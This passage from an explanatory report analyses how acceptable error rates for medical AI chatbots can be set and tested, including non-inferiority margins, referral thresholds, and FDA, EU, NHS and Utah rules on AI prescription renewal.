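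A test may also find no errors because it was easy. *From risk classification to clinical action* found no harmful advice on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes, but warns that this "does not establish autonomous safety". The test left out patients with active ulcers and gave the models tidy, complete information. A cap is therefore more useful for deciding when to withdraw a tool than for deciding whether to approve it. A hospital can count serious errors after launch and stop using the tool when the count shows the rate is too high, though by then some patients will have been exposed to them.

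### Testing whether a tool is acceptably close to current care

A hospital may accept a tool that is no better than current care if it saves time or reaches more patients. A trial can't prove that two error rates are identical, so researchers test for non-inferiority. They agree in advance on a margin, the largest increase in the error rate they would tolerate, and conclude that the tool is non-inferior only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below that margin.

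Suppose that treatment fails in 2% of patients and the margin is half a percentage point. If the two arms are truly equal, the number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / margin²

where p is the failure rate. The value 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided test at 2.5%, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. This gives 7.85 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 12,300.

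If the trial assigns clinicians rather than patients to use the tool, researchers multiply the sample size, n, by a design effect to allow for clustering. The Kenyan trial used a design effect of 1.5.

| Margin, in percentage points | Patients per arm | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 12,300 | 18,450 |
| 0.25 | 49,200 | 73,800 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, so trial designers may be tempted to choose a wide one. A margin of half a percentage point would allow failures to rise by a quarter, from 20 to 25 per 1,000 patients. In a network with 400,000 visits a year, that could mean 2,000 more failures annually.

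The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), written for drug trials, requires a clinical reason for the size of the margin. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a meaningful loss, the researchers should say so instead of picking a margin they can achieve. They also shouldn't widen the margin because they expect other advantages, such as convenience. Applied to a medical chatbot, this rule would stop researchers from designing a trial that tolerates more treatment failures because they hope the chatbot will save doctors' time. A regulator could still weigh time saved against a small loss once a trial had shown both.

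### Applying a margin to the Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. With a margin of half a percentage point, or five more failures per 1,000, the tool would pass because the whole interval is below the margin.

This proves little, because no one set a margin until the trial's results were known. Anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that the trial will pass, which here means any margin above one per 1,000. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting margins afterwards for this reason, and rarely accepts a change of aim from superiority to non-inferiority once a trial has begun. The Kenyan researchers do not claim non-inferiority.

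The pass also depends on the statistical adjustment. In the raw counts, the tool arm had 1.5 more failures per 1,000, with an interval from about four fewer to seven more. Allowing for the design effect widens the interval to between six fewer and nine more. Both intervals cross the margin. The adjusted estimate is probably better, as explained earlier, but a conclusion about safety should not depend on which estimate someone prefers. The 32 extra patients lost from the tool arm, about seven per 1,000, could also exceed the whole margin.

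Mixing between the arms is a further problem. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, and a software fault briefly gave some control officers access to it. Mixing makes the two arms more alike. In a trial looking for a benefit, this makes the benefit harder to find, so a positive result is still trustworthy, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make a harmful tool look acceptable.

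Even when the margin is set in advance, a finding of non-inferiority can depend on how the predictions are expressed. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a complication of bleeding around the brain. In the planned analysis, the model was non-inferior in all three phases of the illness. However, the model gave exact probabilities, while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers sorted the model's probabilities into the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

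### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A margin applies to one outcome, but many tools trade one kind of error for another. A tool that decides whom to refer can miss emergencies or refer people needlessly. If a missed emergency is M times as bad as a needless referral, referring a patient is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above

1 / (1 + M)

If M is 50, the threshold is about 2%. A clinic that considers missed cases worse should refer at lower probabilities and accept more false alarms.

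The same weighing can decide between two tools. Suppose a cautious tool misses 5% of emergencies and needlessly refers 50% of other patients, while a selective one misses 10% and needlessly refers 20%. For 1,000 patients:

| | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% have an emergency, cautious tool | 5 | 450 |
| 10% have an emergency, selective tool | 10 | 180 |
| 1% have an emergency, cautious tool | 0.5 | 495 |
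| 1% have an emergency, selective tool | 1 | 198 |

Where 10% of patients have an emergency, the cautious tool avoids five missed cases but makes 270 extra referrals, or 54 for each missed case avoided. Where only 1% do, it makes 594 for each. A health service that considers a missed emergency 100 times as bad as a needless referral should therefore use the cautious tool in an emergency department and the selective one in a clinic with few emergencies. If it counted all wrong decisions equally, it would choose the selective tool in both settings. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2022) apply this kind of analysis in *Human Versus Machine* to comparisons between clinicians and software, where the better choice can also depend on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the disease is.

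The difficulty is agreeing on M, since patients, doctors and whoever pays for the referrals may each give a different number. But a clinic makes this trade-off whenever it sets a tool's threshold, even if it refuses to choose a number, and stating the number at least lets others challenge it.

### Letting the tool decline uncertain cases

A tool can also lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and the tool gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 100 are hard and it gets 20% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. If it passes 100 questions to a clinician, the benefit depends on which ones it picks:

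| Questions the tool declines | Coverage | Errors among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.9% |
| 100 at random | 90% | 2.9% |
| 50 hard and 50 routine | 90% | 2.1% |
| All 100 hard ones | 90% | 1.0% |

An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, since a developer can reach almost any target by declining enough questions. The declined questions still need answers. If clinicians get 15 of the 100 hard questions wrong, the total number of errors falls from 29 to 24. If they get 25 wrong, it rises to 34, even though the tool's own error rate is much lower.

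Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a method of this kind for cancer screening. The hospital sets reliability targets in advance for ruling disease in and out, and cases that meet neither target fall into a "Gray Zone" for human review. The researchers tested two algorithms with US regulatory clearance, and the one with better overall scores was less safe under the strictest requirements. This can happen because an overall score averages over many thresholds, while a strict target depends only on the cases where the algorithm is most certain.

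Language models are harder to use this way because they are poor at identifying which of their answers are doubtful. In the study of bleeding around the brain, the model's confidence score did not reliably predict its accuracy. The radiology models described earlier also had nearly as much confidence in their high-risk errors as in their correct answers. A hospital could instead divide questions by topic, for example by sending every question about pregnancy or kidney failure to a person. Some easy questions would then go to a person too, but the hospital would not have to rely on the model's estimate of its certainty.

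### Advice to clinicians, advice to patients and autonomous action

The risk of an answer depends on who receives it. The table below uses the earlier example of a million answers, where 10% of errors are serious, and its catch rates are assumptions.

| Use | Serious errors caught | Serious errors acted on if 2% of answers are wrong | Error rate that would leave 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to clinicians | 80% | 400 | 2% |
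| Advice to patients | 20% | 1,600 | 0.5% |
| Autonomous action | 0% | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Advising clinicians is safer than advising patients only if the clinicians check the model's answers. If they caught only 27% of serious errors, as the emergency doctors did with wrongly expanded abbreviations, 1,460 would get through, close to the figure for patients.

Patients usually can't recognise a wrong dose or a missing warning sign, and someone with chest pain who is falsely reassured may not contact a clinician who could. In Xiao and colleagues' test of patients' questions, the worst of the three chatbots made a major safety error in 10.0% of its answers. But without a chatbot, a patient might rely on a web search or a guess, and many questions don't need a doctor. A sensible limit for patients would be strictest for advice on whether and how soon to seek care, because a mistake there removes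 the chance for a clinician to correct other errors.

When a system acts on its own, for example by renewing prescriptions, nobody can catch an error before it takes effect. Its error rate has to be low enough without human review, and it is safer to start with actions that staff can reverse. Wu and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the case for autonomous AI in Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla's *JAMA* essay, since physicians using GPT-5.4 scored below many AI systems working alone. But it also suggests that physicians who had kept the model's useful suggestions would have scored higher than both.

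In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which judges care by its structures, processes and outcomes. Ranji also co-wrote the NOHARM study, which graded written plans, a measure of process. The Kenyan trial showed that process can improve without a clear change in outcomes. Before a hospital removes the clinician, it would need a trial that measures patients' outcomes and compares the autonomous system with clinicians who have the same tool, because those are the clinicians the system would replace.

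## What regulators and health services require

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom set no general limit on how often a medical language model may be wrong. They consider who will use a tool, what its maker intends it to do and how the maker controls the risks. Utah comes closest to a numeric limit. Physicians there must check each psychiatric prescription renewal by one company's software in advance until the company shows that physicians agree with the software more than 98% of the time.

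### The American exemption for tools that explain their advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

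1. It does not analyse medical images, signals such as an ECG, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

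None of the criteria includes an error rate, so a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from guidelines could qualify without the FDA reviewing how often it is wrong.

The fourth criterion gives developers a reason to use retrieval. The FDA recommends that they identify their sources, including the date or version of a guideline, describe how they validated the software, and point out missing patient information. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. For the tarovexan question, the software would show the edition, the row for 30 to 49 and the patient's clearance of 38. A doctor could then check both whether the citation is genuine and whether the dose fits the patient.

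However, a developer doesn't have to show that clinicians catch errors this way. The FDA suggests usability testing only in some cases. It recognises automation bias, and it excludes tools for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians would have too little time to check them. But citations also made physicians far more likely to accept wrong advice in the false-reliance experiment described earlier, so they can help a tool avoid FDA review while making its mistakes harder to catch.

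The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version, which critics said imposed conditions that the law did not require, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This matters for guideline chatbots because a dosing question usually has one right answer. The FDA's examples show where it draws the line:

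| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

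The differences concern urgency and the type of data, not accuracy. However, the law lets the US health secretary withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Software that is not exempt generally needs evidence that it is safe and effective. On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its own guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, though it still refers developers to an international document with the same title. When the agency's digital health advisers discussed generative AI devices in November 2024, the FDA asked them about evidence before release, risk management and monitoring after release, but did not ask for a maximum error rate.

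### Medical devices and the AI Act in Europe

EU law also regulates software according to the purpose its maker intends. Software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment is a medical device and must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use, as Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. Software goes into a higher risk class if a decision based on it could cause death or serious deterioration. The maker must show that the remaining risks are acceptable weighed against the benefits, but the rules don't set an acceptable error rate.

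The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it in the instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. These requirements were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028.

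### A wrong dose in the NHS risk matrix

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical risk standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. The standards leave the organisation to define acceptable risk, and their guidance includes an example matrix.

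Suppose a hospital's chatbot might retrieve a superseded tarovexan guideline. The old edition gave 10 mg twice daily to everyone with a creatinine clearance of 30 or more, so the woman with a clearance of 38 would get double the current dose and could bleed to death. The death of one patient counts as "major" and the deaths of several as "catastrophic". These are the matrix's scores for those two levels of severity:

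| Likelihood | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 5 |
| High | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

A risk rated 5 is unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce one rated 4. It can tolerate a 3 only if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if further reduction is impractical or would cost more than it is worth.

The hospital first judges that the overdose has a medium likelihood of killing one patient, which scores 3. The developer then deletes old editions of the guideline, shows the edition date with each answer and adds software that checks every dose against the current table. If these controls make a death very unlikely, the score falls to 2. But an old guideline could make the chatbot wrong about every patient with reduced kidney function. If the hospital rates the hazard as catastrophic for that reason, the same controls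 reduce the score only from 4 to 3.

The result depends heavily on judgement, because the matrix describes likelihood in words. On the scale that Asgari and colleagues used for clinical notes, cutting an error rate from 0.9% to 0.009% would not change the score. A hospital can also list "the clinician will check the answer" as a control, but this justifies a lower score only if its staff catch most such errors.

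The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies separate rules. In 2023 it said that a language model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to count as a medical device, while a general-purpose model is unlikely to if its developer makes no medical claims. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

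### Utah's staged release from human review

Utah can temporarily waive some of its laws so that companies can test AI under supervision. Its first such agreement on prescriptions lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. State and federal law would not normally allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

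The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. A later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, follows the same stages but adds pass marks:

| Stage | Physicians' review | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
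|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients or requests | Every case, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | None stated | More than 98% agreement |
| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | None stated | More than 99% agreement |
| After that | A monthly sample | None stated | None stated |

Doctronic proposed its own stages, and Utah wrote them into the agreement. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the 98% and 99% thresholds as requirements for Legion but doesn't explain who chose them or why.

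Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's first threshold. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the remaining cases, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician was counted. The second review could only raise the figure, because it apparently excluded renewals the first physician had approved.

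The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce needless referrals but could also let through more renewals that a physician would have stopped.

### What 98% agreement can show

Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements with physicians in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. The first threshold is imprecise because 250 requests is a small sample. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing it, and a system that passes with four disagreements could have a long-run rate of up to about 4%.

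The main problem is that agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and a larger sample would not solve it. Suppose 3% of the AI's renewals are wrong and physicians notice 27% of the mistakes, the same share of wrongly expanded abbreviations that the emergency doctors caught. The physicians would object to about eight renewals in 1,000 and miss another 22 that were wrong, yet the system would probably meet both thresholds. The state could test for this by planting cases with known errors among those the physicians review.

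The thresholds could also be too strict. If two physicians would agree with each other on only 95% of renewals, an excellent system would probably fail. Utah seems to recognise this problem, because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies' public reports to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other (*Regulatory Relief Process*).

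Disagreements also vary in seriousness. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the company had rated the risk in every disputed case as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians still had to authorise every renewal, so this record can't show what the AI would do alone. Before the launch, Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

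### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to Medical Economics' *Utah's AI prescription pilot survives pushback* (2026), the board argues that renewals are clinical decisions that can reveal a wrong dose or a drug interaction, and it fears that automation could prolong outdated treatment.

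Doctronic's drug list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners whose doses can depend on kidney function. If a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last prescription, renewing the same dose could be dangerous. The AI must ask about new medical events and recent laboratory tests and pass the case to a physician if something has changed, so its safety depends on recognising which renewals are not routine.

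The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician reviews every renewal in the first stage and that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the second. This answers the board's objection only for the first stage, which the pilot was still in after seven months. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000.

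Responsibility is also unsettled. Patients can still sue the company, but the state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline the doctor named on an AI renewal just for relying on it. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the *JAMA Health Forum* analysis that counted the 192 drugs credited the Doctronic pilot with meaningful safeguards but called for independent evaluation and public reporting of its performance. The state has since begun an independent review.

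Utah has expanded the programme. In October 2026 it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's newest pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

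### General chatbots

Utah's agreement covers Doctronic's prescription renewals but not its free health chat, which had handled more than 14 million conversations when the company applied. The state therefore gets monthly reports on at most a few hundred renewals, and the agreement requires none on the chat.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT fall into a similar gap because device rules depend on what the maker intends a product for. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, even if the same software would be exempt when advising doctors. But a company can present its chatbot as an assistant for any subject and argue that medical advice is not its intended purpose, however often people ask for it. Gaps can also affect tools built for clinics. Kenya's regulator found that AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, was outside its scope.

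In the EU, ChatGPT has not undergone a conformity assessment, so doctors are not authorised to use it for clinical decisions, but some do. Petersson and colleagues analysed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians between December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents described using unauthorised AI tools for second opinions, rare cases and messages to patients. The survey admitted only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common this is. The researchers argue that prohibition alone won't work, because the tools meet needs that hospital systems do not. Prohibition may also leave managers unaware of errors, since they can't monitor a tool that staff are not supposed to use.

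This arrangement can discourage safer products. In Europe, a guideline chatbot built for clinicians needs a conformity assessment, while a general chatbot that answers the same question without retrieving guidelines may not. Regulators could close this gap by judging products on foreseeable use instead of stated purpose. But nearly any chatbot or search engine can answer a medical question, so regulators would need a further test, such as how often people use a product for medical advice or whether its maker encourages them to.

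### Fixed numeric limits in law

Regulators can set numeric limits for some devices. US rules for one class of continuous glucose monitors require a study to show that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. The lower end of the confidence interval must exceed 85%, so a small study can fail even when its observed percentage is above 85%. Legion's agreement thresholds, as the state describes them, have no such allowance for chance.

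A legal limit would hold all developers of medical chatbots to the same target, and hospitals that lack the staff to evaluate a tool could rely on it. However, a chatbot's error rate depends on the questions and the definition of an error, whereas a glucose reading has one correct value that a laboratory can measure. If a law set a limit of 3% without defining an error, developers could choose a definition that allowed them to meet it.

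A law that specified the definition, the test questions, the graders and the share of questions the tool must answer would be slow to change, and developers could train their models to do well on the known test. A single error limit would not account for differences in expected harm between tasks, and could block a tool that is better than the care patients now get.

A law could instead specify how developers measure and publish errors, and let regulators or health services set the acceptable rate for each task. Utah's agreements already partly separate these decisions. Legion's thresholds are in a 12-month agreement rather than a statute, so the state can tighten them or end the pilot without waiting for the legislature.
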